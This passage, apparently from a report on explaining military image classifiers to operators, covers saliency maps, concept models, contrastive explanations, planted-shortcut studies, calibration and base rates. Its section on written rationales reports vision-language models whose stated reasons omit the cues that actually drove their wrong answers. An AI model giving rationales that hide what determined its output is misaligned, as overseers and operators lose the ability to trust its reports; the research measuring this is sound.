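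This simple version labelled a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, as a parachute, because the ibex and many of the parachutes appeared against a blue sky with clouds. A user who saw the parachute pictures could guess that the sky had caused the error. A more detailed version cuts each image into 49 patches, looks for matching patches in the 50 nearest training images, ranks those images again by the five best matches and shows the matching patches on the screen. This version matched the ibex's body to other ibexes and got the label right. The patch-matching classifiers were one to two points less accurate than a standard network on ordinary photographs, but one to five points more accurate on unusual images such as sketches.

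The choice of examples affects what the operator can learn. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) describes a method that stores both typical examples of each class and examples close to the boundary with another class. For the lorry with the pipe, a typical launcher would probably make the label look right, while a lorry that the developers had found hard to tell from a launcher might raise doubt. Even well-chosen radar images are little help to operators who have not been trained to read them.

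### Named concepts

A saliency map marks part of an image but does not show what the network found there. In a *concept bottleneck model*, the classifier first scores the image for a list of recognisable, named features, such as "long cylindrical load", and then calculates the class from those scores alone. The operator sees how much each feature raised or lowered the class score.

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, a study mainly by researchers at the defence company Thales, tried this on overhead images of vehicles, aircraft and vessels. They drew up 73 concepts. For each object that a detector found, they scored concepts about its shape and colour on a tight crop, and concepts about its surroundings on a crop ten times as wide and high. A general image-and-text model measured how well each phrase matched the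 crop. The class score is a constant plus one term for each concept that matters:

score = constant + Σ_j f_j(c_j)

Here c_j is the score for concept j, and f_j is a curve, learned from data, that converts that score into points for or against the class. In one example, the object was a car only a few pixels across. The two features that counted most towards "vehicle" were the surrounding road and "white blurry shape on darker background". Four features associated with aircraft or boats counted against that class. An operator could see at once that the classification relied partly on the road.

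The concept model matched the original detector's labels 93% of the time with about ten concepts per class and 88% with three, so it does not fully explain that detector. Developers can avoid this mismatch by using the concept model itself to assign the labels, but each concept score still comes from a neural network without an explanation. Concept names can also be misleading. In a simpler type of concept model that Bénard and colleagues used for comparison, "streetlights and road signs" counted towards the class "Sea & Lake".

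Developers can now build such a model without training it on labelled images. Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026), in *APERTURE*, classified satellite images of industrial sites by asking a vision-language model, a model that takes in both images and text, whether each expected part was visible. They applied the softmax formula to the model's raw scores for the answers "yes" and "no":

c = exp(z_yes / τ) / [exp(z_yes / τ) + exp(z_no / τ)]

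The constant τ controls how extreme the numbers are. The score for a class is the average of c over its parts. A chimney may take up less than 0.4% of the image, so the program zooms in on one quarter at a time to look for small parts. An expert can also correct a concept without retraining the model. In a military version, an operator might change "canister: present" to "absent" and see whether the label changes. This model, like Bénard and colleagues', is limited by its list of concepts, so if the list has no entry for pipes, the explanation cannot mention the pipe.

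### Why this class and not that one?

The operator who doubts the lorry's classification has one particular alternative in mind. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish the question "Why A?" from the *contrastive* question "Why A and not B?", and note that most saliency maps answer only the first. They also distinguish questions about a class, such as a breed of dog, from questions about a group, such as dogs in general. The group often matters more to an operator, because mistaking one type of civilian lorry for another is rarely important.

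The simplest step is to list the *rival classes*, the other classes that the evidence might support, with their scores. *PAHD* (Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a radar classifier, partly funded by the US Army, that does this for the top few classes and shows the most influential pixels beside them. In one MSTAR example, it labelled a BTR-70 personnel carrier as a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, with scores of 46% for the BMP-2 and 39% for the BTR-70. The influential pixels were scattered over the background. Wijeratne and colleagues advise decision-makers to allow for the background when the classifier is wrong, but an operator doesn't know when it is wrong. Scattered pixels could warn the operator only if they were rare among correct labels, and the paper gives examples of the pattern without counting how often it occurs.

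A program can also draw a separate heat map for each candidate class. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by HENSOLDT, a German maker of military sensors, and Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute, gives a military example. An officer on a submarine is looking at a whaling ship through the periscope camera, and the software cannot classify it clearly as civilian or military. To show that such software is feasible, the white paper describes a classifier trained on the 20 most common classes in a database of the world's naval ships. The classifier gave the whaling ship 28% for "training ship", which the white paper treats as a more or less civilian class, and 20% for "patrol boat", a military one.

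The officer opens a display with one RISE map for each label. The map for the military label highlights the front of the ship, and the map for the civilian label highlights the rigging. The officer zooms in on the front, sees a harpoon for hunting whales, and concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat. The harpoon had raised the military score, so the officer discounts that score. Since the vessel is still heading towards the submarine, the officer orders a dive to avoid a collision.

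The two maps show where the evidence for each of the two classes is in the image, and the officer has to know what a harpoon is to interpret them. The example shows that the method can work, but not how often it would. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB chose the image specially and invented the scenario with the officer; they tested no users. The two maps also covered classes that together received only 48% of the classifier's score, with the rest shared among the other 18 classes.

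Separate maps help less when they look alike. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, found that many common methods mark nearly the same pixels for a network's first and second choices. Their own method changes Grad-CAM so that it removes the evidence that the chosen class shares with the classes the network most often confuses with it. Let g be the gradient for the chosen class, which records how its score responds to each part of the network's internal grids, and let r be the average gradient for the confusable classes. The program replaces g with

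g′ = g − [(g · r) / (r · r)] × r

This subtracts the part of g that points in the same direction as r, and the program draws the map from what is left. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) uses a more direct method for a single pair of classes. It feeds the difference between the predicted class and a chosen rival back through the network and draws the result with Grad-CAM.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, explain the gap between two raw scores, M = z_A − z_B, in terms of visual patterns that a program extracts from the network. The program starts with all the patterns absent, raises them gradually to their actual levels and adds up the effect of each on M. A positive total means that the pattern favours A, and a negative one means that it favours B. For the lorry, whose raw scores were 4.0 for "launcher" and 3.0 for "civilian lorry",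 invented figures might look like this:

| Feature | Adds to "launcher" | Adds to "civilian lorry" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 2.2 | 2.7 | −0.5 |
| Pipe | 1.8 | 0.3 | +1.5 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |

The body adds more to the launcher score than the pipe does, so an ordinary explanation of that score would list the body first. But the body adds even more to the lorry score, so it counts slightly against "launcher" when the two scores are compared. Only the pipe favours "launcher", so the operator needs to look at the pipe again.

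Visser and colleagues found the same reversal in a network that distinguishes beagles from English foxhounds, where one pattern useful for recognising beagles favoured the foxhound. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the patterns their method ranked highest shifted the gap more than removing random ones did. The researchers are more confident in the order and signs of the results than in the exact sizes. All of these tests used everyday photographs, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work on military images. The method also depends on someone choosing the right rival, since comparing the launcher with a radar vehicle, for example, might not bring out the pipe.

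### Written rationales

A vision-language model can write out its reasons in sentences. *Reframing SAR Target Recognition as Visual Reasoning* (2025) applies this to radar images. The model receives an image and a short list of candidate classes, then writes a chain of reasoning and chooses a class. To support this, the study paired radar images with reasoning that a GPT model had generated. The operator reads something like a short analyst's report, which can mention the object's surroundings and orientation as well as its parts. This text appears to answer every question the other methods do, including why the model chose one class rather than another.

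Written explanations are generated by a model, which can learn to give convincing reasons that did not determine the label. Grad-CAM and RISE, by contrast, calculate their maps from the classifier's own responses. Written explanations therefore need separate testing for *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what drove the output. The same caution applies when a model states its confidence in words. Mondal and colleagues asked Gemma-4-31B for a confidence figure with each of 35,200 answers, and it gave at least 0.9 in 98.7% of them. Because the figure hardly varied, it could not separate strong evidence from weak, so they used the raw scores for "yes" and "no" instead.

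Developers can check a rationale with methods that work on images. Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to a program that writes captions and obtained one map for the word "horse" and another for "carriage". The same technique could show which pixels led a model to write "canister" about the lorry. Developers would have to cover the pipe and run the model again to find out whether the supposed canister also led to the label "launcher".

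## How can an explanation leave out the feature behind an error?

Covering the pipe and running the classifier again helps only an operator who already suspects the pipe. Operators usually don't know which feature caused an error and hope the explanation will show them. An explanation can be accurate and still leave out that feature, because every method shows some influences on the label and omits others.

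### Only the winning class

Many displays explain only the class that the classifier chose. In the white paper by HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB, the classifier labelled a whaling ship a "training ship". A map explaining only that label could have left out the harpoon, which raised the score for "patrol boat". Such an omission would have mattered more if the two scores had been swapped, because the officer would have seen a military label and a map that marked the front of the ship but not the rigging, which counted towards a civilian class.

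An explanation can also leave out evidence against the chosen class. Suppose a classifier labels a car ferry as a landing ship because both have a bow ramp. The ferry's rows of passenger windows lower the landing-ship score, but not by enough to change the label. Grad-CAM drops such evidence, so its map would show the windows the same way it shows irrelevant background, such as the sea.

### Only the top few features

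Many displays list only the strongest features because screen space and operators' time are limited. In an invented example, a classifier labels a friendly tank as an enemy T-72 with a score of 0.92. The score would be 0.05 with the whole image hidden, and a Shapley calculation divides the 0.87 difference among the regions of the image.

| Region | Contribution to "T-72" | Shown to the operator |
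|---|---|---|
| Turret | 0.20 | Yes |
| Tracks | 0.15 | Yes |
| Barrel | 0.10 | Yes |
| 60 patches of ground, 0.007 each | 0.42 | No |

The list looks convincing because the vehicle does have a turret, tracks and a barrel, but a friendly tank has them too, so they are weak evidence of its type. The patches of ground together contribute 0.42, more than twice as much as the turret, and could easily have determined the label if most of the T-72s in the training images stood on similar ground.

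A longer list would hardly help, since ten more entries would add only 0.07. A heat map has the same weakness. If full red stands for the turret's 0.20, each patch of ground gets 3.5% of full colour and looks blank. The ground would rank first only if the developers had treated it as a single region, as Li and colleagues did when they calculated clutter's share of the score in MSTAR images. Developers have to decide this before they know whether the ground matters.

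HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB propose a display of this kind in another invented scenario, about guarding a military camp. An airborne sensor tracks a group of people approaching, and the officer's screen shows the features that contributed most to the system's prediction. The system classifies them as people with high confidence but assigns similar confidence to "playing" and "running". The officer finds out that they are children only after pointing a camera at them. No list of features from the airborne sensor could have included their age, because the objects in its images are so small that the software can estimate only rough classes, mainly from size.

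### Features without a place or a name

A heat map colours places in an image, so it cannot single out a cue that is spread across the whole image, such as a blurred background, the grain of radar speckle or the angle of the sensor. Suppose that most training images of launchers came from one radar mode and most images of lorries from another. When the satellite switches modes, the classifier starts to label lorries as launchers. The heat map cannot show the radar mode, and may well colour the brightest reflections from the lorry instead. A concept model would also miss the cause unless "radar mode" was one of its concepts.

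The cause can also be something missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a patch planted in the training images. It often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, so the user could not see that the missing patch had caused the error. Similarly, a military classifier that has seen lorries only on roads might label a lorry in a field as a launcher. Grad-CAM could then highlight the lorry, even though the missing road caused the error.

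Heat maps sometimes highlight the place where a missing cue would have been. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on pictures of cats and cars, with a small white square in the top-left corner of every car picture. The network labelled 98% of test images correctly when they had the square but only 63% when they did not. When the square was present, the hottest point of the heat map fell on it in 100% of images with Grad-CAM and 96% with a simpler gradient method. When the square was absent, the hottest point still fell in that corner in 92% of images with Grad-CAM and 56% with the simpler method. A user who saw a red patch over an empty corner might well dismiss it as noise. The textbook concludes that such tools can reveal a shortcut, but "only if you know to check".

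### Evidence that had no effect

A classifier can make an error by ignoring a feature it should have used, and an explanation that shows only what influenced the label will leave that feature out. Suppose a classifier labels a military ambulance as an armoured personnel carrier because of its hull and wheels, and the red cross on the side makes no difference to the score. A heat map of influence leaves the red cross uncoloured, just like the empty sky. The map is completely faithful, since it shows what drove the label, but it doesn't draw the operator's attention to the one feature that would correct the error. Greater faithfulness cannot solve this problem, because the operator also needs to know what the classifier ignored.

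A similar gap arises when the classifier has no class for the object. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB acknowledge that the whaling ship seems to have been unknown to their classifier. Both of the officer's maps therefore explained wrong labels, and no map could show the evidence for "whaling ship". The white paper takes the similarly low scores for several classes as a sign that the system can detect its own uncertainty. Low scores were a useful warning for this image, but they are not a general safeguard, since unknown tankers tended to get higher scores than familiar ships in tests by Awais and colleagues. If a classifier labels a mobile crane "launcher" with a score of 0.95, the explanation will present the crane's folded boom as evidence for a launcher.

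### Choices about the display

Designers also decide when an explanation appears. In the submarine scenario, the software labels two other vessels as civilian but gives the officer heat maps only for the whaling ship, after a warning that its scores are too close together. In this design, a patrol boat that the classifier labelled "fishing vessel" with high confidence would trigger no warning, so the officer would see no maps. The officer would therefore get no explanation for the errors they are least likely to suspect.

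Someone has to decide how many classes to explain, how weak an influence must be before its colour fades out, and which regions or concepts to count. Showing everything would also hide the important features, because an operator with 72 seconds for a decision can't read separate figures for sixty patches of ground.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Invented examples can show that an omission is possible but not how well explanations work in practice. To measure that, researchers need classifiers whose faults they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created such classifiers by planting shortcuts in training images. They used photographs of ten dog breeds, X-rays of arthritic knees, and X-rays of children's hands, which show how mature the bones are. They added a hospital tag, a pattern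 of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

They then checked that each network had really learned the shortcut, using what they call the *spurious score*:

score = P[f(x + c) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j]

Here, c is the planted signal and j is the class it accompanied in training. f(x) is the network's label for an image x without the signal, and x + c is the same image with the signal added. The score is the share of images not labeled j without the signal that are labeled j with it. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as relying on the signal if the score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and every signal.

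They tested four kinds of heat map, all based on how the class score responds to small changes in each pixel. To compare two maps, they used an index of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and more than 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

- *Known signal:* the shortcut network's map for an image with the signal, against an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
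- *Cause for concern:* the shortcut network's map for an image without the signal, against a normal network's map for the same image. A high value is bad, because the faulty network would look normal.
- *False alarm:* the normal network's map for an image with the signal, against the shortcut network's map for the same image. A high value is bad, because the normal network would look faulty.

The table gives the range across the four kinds of heat map for the hand X-rays.

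| Comparison | Good result | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but they didn't highlight the blur even when it was present. So if a classifier had learned to recognise launchers by a blurred background, its maps could fail to ever highlight the blur.

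The maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared normal networks' maps with the ideal map of the tag and found a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61, so the maps partly marked a tag that the networks hardly used. *Feature salience* (2026), which reports experiments with watermarks and image brightness, reaches the related conclusion that explanations reflect how conspicuous a feature is rather than how useful it is for the task. If a map shows red over a bright object beside a vehicle, an operator can't conclude that the object affected the label.

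The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut when the signal is missing from the image. One method's score of 0.75 for the tag fits that conclusion, but the other three scored 0.35 to 0.39, only weak similarity on the study's scale, so their maps did look different for the faulty networks. But a user with just one network has no normal map for comparison and may not notice anything unusual.

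Two other kinds of explanation also depended on knowing what to look for. One, TCAV, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them specifically. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. The scores for other concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, did not show that anything was wrong. The other method ranks the training images that most influenced a result. To find the tag this way, a user has to choose an X-ray with a tag and notice that the top-ranked training images have tags too. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a program that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

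### What users made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge networks that identified dog breeds. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts, but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

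| Explanation | Normal network, users not told | Shortcut network, users not told | Shortcut network, users told |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been told about shortcuts, heat maps and concept scores lowered the faulty network's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Only people who had been told about possible shortcuts and also saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty network, giving it a median rating of 2. The warning also had a drawback, since three of the four groups that received it gave the normal network a 3.

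These participants were judging a whole network for dog breeds, without the time pressure of a targeting cell. An operator's task is harder in one respect, because the operator has to judge a single label. Operators may know far more about military vehicles than the participants knew about dogs, which could help with visible features such as the pipe but would not help with a blur that the map does not show.

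### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contained more information than these results suggest. They first tested the measures on two sets of artificial heat maps, one that marked the shortcut perfectly and one that was pure noise. The cause-for-concern measure was 0.991 for the perfect maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguished between them.

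Their alternative was to train a second classifier, a detector, to recognise faulty networks from their explanations. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The detector learned from explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and they tested it on explanations from the other 60 networks. In theory, the detector's average error in bits should approach

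error ≈ 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if faulty and normal networks produce the same range of explanations and 1 if the two ranges never overlap. Real detectors were seldom accurate enough for this estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues simply reported the percentage of correct answers, with 50% being no better than a guess.

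On one set of simple computer-generated shapes, the detector was right 99% to 100% of the time using heat maps. It did well even with images that had no planted signal and came from unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would alert a person. On another set of shapes, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time using heat maps and 80% to 89% using influential training images.

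The two studies are compatible, because one tested what people could find in explanations and the other tested what a trained detector could find. The detector also had an advantage over an operator, because it learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted into faulty and normal, and its test networks had the same planted signal. It could recognise a familiar fault in a new network, but this doesn't show that it could discover a fault nobody had thought of. Such a detector might help developers screen a classifier before use, though the method would first need testing on images more complicated than coloured shapes.

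### Reasons that do not match the cause

Written rationales could avoid several of these omissions, since a sentence can mention blur, a missing road or a rival class. But they must be faithful, meaning that they describe what actually influenced the model's answer. Researchers have tested faithfulness by planting cues in images, or removing objects from them, and comparing the effect on the answer with the model's written rationale.

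Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested 12 models on photographs in which the background or a person's gender could mislead them. In one task, the models classified birds as water birds or land birds. One model was right 96% of the time when the bird appeared in its usual surroundings and 64% when it did not. In 41% to 94% of the cases examined, depending on the model, the rationale stated that the model had relied on the background. In the other task, the models classified celebrities' hair as blond or not blond, and they tended to do better when gender and hair colour matched the usual pattern. Many rationales mentioned gender, but they stated that the model had relied on it in only 0% to 1% of cases.

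Balasubramanian and colleagues hypothesize that models mention a cue when it sounds reasonable to rely on it. The two tasks are not a perfect comparison, because gender affected accuracy by only a few points in most models. If the hypothesis is right, a rationale might mention that a vehicle stood in a military compound but not that the label depended on the thickness of the box drawn around it. In a separate test of which object was closer to the camera, a thicker box influenced some models' answers, but their rationales hardly ever mentioned it.

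Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, took 50 pictures of coloured shapes that the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had described correctly and added marks that pointed to a wrong answer. The model then gave that wrong answer for 44 of the pictures, and in 40 of those cases its rationale did not mention the mark. When the researchers added a misleading sentence as well, the model gave the wrong answer for 49 pictures, but only six rationales mentioned neither cue. The rationales were therefore more open about the misleading cues even though the answers were less accurate, but 35 of the 49 mentioned the sentence and left out the mark.

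Newer models can do the same. In a test that combined both kinds of cue, a GPT-6 model followed the misleading suggestion on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity, and none of the 19 rationales mentioned it. On 48 pictures with recoloured objects, the same model never followed the suggestion. The samples are small, but they show that a model that does well on one task can still do badly on another.

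One possible remedy is to require the model to give its evidence before its answer and to mention any cues. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tried this on 40 pictures with both kinds of misleading cue. The number of wrong answers that did not mention a cue fell from six to zero, but the model still gave the suggested wrong answer for 39 of the 40 pictures. An operator would have received the same wrong label with a fuller rationale, which might still help if the operator recognised the cue as irrelevant.

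Planted marks are artificial, so it is useful to know whether rationales mention ordinary objects that matter. Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, built more than 5,000 test cases from about 3,400 photographs, using image-editing software to remove one object in each case. They measured the effect on the model's answer as

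shift = ½ × Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

where p_k and q_k are the probabilities of answer k before and after the removal. In the example of the lorry, removing the pipe would cut the launcher score from 0.67 to 0.29 and raise the other scores by the same total, which is a shift of 0.38. If rationales were faithful, they would mention objects with large shifts more often than objects with small ones.

Rationales were only slightly more likely to mention an object when the shift was larger. When the model reasoned before answering, the average correlation between the shift and a mention of the object, across eight models, was 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other, where 0 means no relationship. It rose to 0.30 and 0.26 when the model answered first and explained afterwards. This is surprising, since reasoning written before the answer might seem more likely to reflect its causes. The true relationship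 is probably somewhat stronger, because errors in the data tend to weaken a correlation. A manual check of 141 examples found faulty edits or descriptions in about 12% and errors in detecting a mention in about 8%. Even so, an operator could not assume that a rationale would mention an object just because it mattered.

One reason may be that a model's visual reasoning has little effect on its answer. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied models whose reasoning mixes text with visual information. Corrupting the visual information left the answers almost unchanged, while altering the text changed them significantly. The researchers attribute this to training that rewarded models for including visual information without checking whether it was correct.

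### Why one explanation is not enough

Suppose two classifiers both label the lorry with the pipe as a launcher, with the same score and the same heat map. One mislabels 2% of lorries that carry long, cylindrical loads, and the other mislabels 40%. The operator cannot tell which classifier produced the label, because they differ only on other images. Even a perfect explanation of one label would not show how often a feature leads to errors. Finding that out requires testing the classifier on many images, just as Adebayo and colleagues needed many images to calculate a spurious score.

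The explanation an operator sees may also leave out a shortcut. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that explanations may not reveal a shortcut every time, even when the model uses it consistently. Recent methods therefore combine explanations from many inputs. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) looked for sounds that recurred in the explanations of a classifier's labels. They found, for example, that a model was using laughter to recognise applause, though the laughter might have seemed a coincidence in a single clip.

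People may still miss a pattern they cannot see. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, point out that most analyses of heat maps go image by image and assume that a person could see the shortcut. They propose an automated audit that locates suspicious regions from correlations between heat maps. Developers have time to run such an audit, but an operator looking at one vehicle does not.

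The tests also need images chosen to expose shortcuts, since ordinary test sets often share those in the training data, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) warns. For the launcher classifier, developers would need images in which the suspected feature appears without the class, or the class without the feature, such as lorries carrying pipes and launchers without visible canisters. If the classifier labelled 60 of 200 lorries with pipes as launchers, they would know that pipes can mislead it and roughly how often. A display can warn an operator about pipes only if someone has already run such a test.

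## What should an explanation show the operator?

An operator who knows that pipes mislead the classifier can look again at the lorry's load and may be able to tell within seconds whether the classifier is wrong. That knowledge won't help with a vehicle seen from an untested angle, or one that drove away an hour ago. Operators need different information to catch different errors. The table lists seven kinds of information, with a rough judgement of how much of the operator's attention each takes.

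| Content | Error it can reveal | Where the information comes from | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the leading rival class | The object fits another class nearly as well | The classifier's scores and internal numbers | Moderate, because the operator compares two sets of evidence |
| Known error-prone features, and whether they are present | A familiar mistake, such as reading a pipe as a canister | Tests on many images, plus a feature detector or the operator's own look | Low, if the display lists only features that are present |
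| Current conditions compared with tested ones | The scene, angle, sensor or type of object is new to the classifier | Image records and test results | Low, if a line appears only when something differs |
| Calibrated confidence | The label is weak | Labelled test images from similar conditions | Very low, but the number is easy to misread |
| Missing or hidden evidence | Nobody has seen the parts that would settle the matter | A list of the parts experts expect for each class | Moderate |
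| Source and age of the data | The object has moved, or two reports come from one sensor | Sensor records | Very low |
| A further check | An error that the image alone cannot reveal | Other sensors, records or people | High, often minutes |

Much of the information an explanation should show the operator comes from outside the classifier. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it could improve decisions. They prove that an explanation computed only from the image and the classifier's label adds nothing for an ideal reader, who could already extract everything useful from the image. A heat map may still help real operators notice something. Operators also don't know how often each combination of image and label is right, as the ideal reader does, and test results can provide that information. The age of an image or a reading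 from a second sensor could help even the ideal reader, because neither is in the image.

### Rival classes and error-prone features

The display should show the evidence for the highest-scoring class that would lead to a different action, which is not always the class with the second-highest score. If a classifier gives a vehicle 0.60 for one type of enemy tank, 0.25 for another and 0.10 for a tracked excavator, the display should show the evidence for the excavator.

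Showing evidence for two classes does not always help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explaining the two most likely labels left accuracy unchanged for book reviews and lowered it by two percentage points for beer reviews. The participants could read the reviews themselves, so the explanations added little to the information they had already used. Explanations may help more when an operator is looking at a small, blurred vehicle, but the experiment did not test this.

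For an error-prone feature, the operator needs to know what the feature is, which wrong label it tends to produce and how often. The display could show, for example, "pipes on lorries: labelled launcher in 60 of 200 tests". The number of tests matters because the error rate is less certain when there are fewer of them. By a standard statistical method, 60 errors in 200 tests are consistent with a true rate of about 24% to 37%, while 6 in 20 are consistent with about 15% to 52%.

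The system must also establish whether the feature is present now. A second program could look for pipes, but it could make mistakes too. For visible features, asking the operator "Is the load a pipe?" may be enough. Nobody can answer such a question about the texture of the ground in a radar image, so the software would have to hide the ground, run the classifier again and report whether the label changed.

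A warning about pipes could also make operators reject real launchers, whose canisters look like pipes. The weight the warning deserves depends on how common launchers are, how often the classifier labels them correctly, and how often it mistakes pipes for launchers.

### Why the error rate for one type matters

Suppose 1,000 vessels pass through a strait and 20 of them are military. The classifier flags 19 of the military vessels (95%) and 49 of the 980 civilian ones (5%). It has labelled 95% of all the vessels correctly, but only 19 of its 68 flags (28%) are right, because civilian vessels are so much more common.

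Now suppose the classifier misclassifies one civilian type, a trawler with a tall gantry, as military 40% of the time. Among 1,000 vessels that look like this trawler, again including 20 military ones, it flags 19 military vessels and 392 trawlers. Only 19 of these 411 flags, about 5%, are correct.

Both results follow from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of military vessels flagged / share of civilian vessels flagged)

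The odds before the flag are 20 to 980. Multiplying by 0.95/0.05 gives 19 to 49, and multiplying by 0.95/0.40 gives 19 to 392. The odds before the flag vary by location. Near a naval base where 200 of every 1,000 vessels are military, the same classifier would be correct for 190 of 230 flags, or 83%.

A single classifier can produce both the 28% and the 5%. The next table covers 10,000 vessels in the strait, 1,000 of which look like the trawler.

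| Vessels | Military | Civilian | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that look like the trawler | 20 | 980 | 19 | 392 | 5% |
| 9,000 others | 180 | 8,820 | 171 | 98 | 64% |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 | 190 | 490 | 28% |

Overall accuracy is still 95%, but a flag on a vessel that looks like the trawler is almost certainly wrong, while a flag on any other vessel is more likely right than wrong. The flag looks the same in both cases, so the operator can tell which flags are unreliable only from the error rate for that type of vessel.

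Real classifiers show differences of this size. When Awais and colleagues trained and tested models on images from the same radar satellite, the best model labelled 76% of ships correctly, but it recognised 93% of cargo ships, 37% of fishing vessels and only 29% of tankers. They recommend reporting accuracy for each class whenever conditions change. An operator also needs to know which wrong labels the model tends to give each class.

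The wording of these rates may also matter. Probasco and colleagues prefer statements about past cases to predictions. Here, that would mean "of 411 flags on similar vessels, 19 were right" instead of "5% chance of a warship". *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) reports that research is divided on whether such counts improve people's reasoning. Counts at least show how much testing the rate is based on.

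### Confidence and current conditions

Developers test calibration by sorting labels into groups with similar confidence scores. For each group, they compare the average score with the share of labels that were right, then combine the gaps into the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of labels in group b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated classifier has an error of zero.

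The usual fix is *temperature scaling*, which divides every raw score by a constant T before applying the softmax formula. Developers choose T using labelled images. With T = 2, the vehicle on the road would get 0.47 for "launcher" instead of 0.67, and 0.29 for "civilian lorry" instead of 0.25. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes, so it can make a wrong label look less certain but cannot correct it.

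Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, compared standard calibration methods on the MSTAR radar images of military vehicles. Temperature scaling worked best whether the network had trained on all the training images or only a tenth of them. Two other methods helped little and sometimes made calibration worse. With a tenth of the images, changing one setting in one of these methods cut the calibration error from 0.30 to 0.06. Scores labeled "calibrated" on a display therefore need test results to support the label.

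Calibration also depends on the mix of objects in the test. Suppose developers test the ship classifier on equal numbers of military and civilian vessels, and it flags 95% of the military vessels and 5% of the civilian ones. Then 95% of its flags are right, and a score of 0.95 on every flag would be perfectly calibrated. In the strait, where 2% of vessels are military, only 28% of its flags would be right. Developers could recalibrate the score to 0.28, but it would still not show the difference between the 5% and the 64%. An operator needs both a calibrated score and the error rates for particular types.

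A change of scene or sensor can break calibration as well. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, notes that the resulting miscalibration can vary by class and region of the image and is hard to correct without labelled images from the new setting. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes the same problem in radar, where detectors become overconfident when the echoes differ from those in training. Even successful recalibration corrects only the confidence scores. In a test on foggy street scenes described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), it improved the scores, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

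The display should compare the conditions of the current image, including the sensor and viewing angle, with those in which developers tested the classifier. For example, it might show "viewing angle 60°, tested only up to 30°". If nobody has tested the classifier in the current conditions, the display should show "untested" instead of an accuracy figure measured in other conditions.

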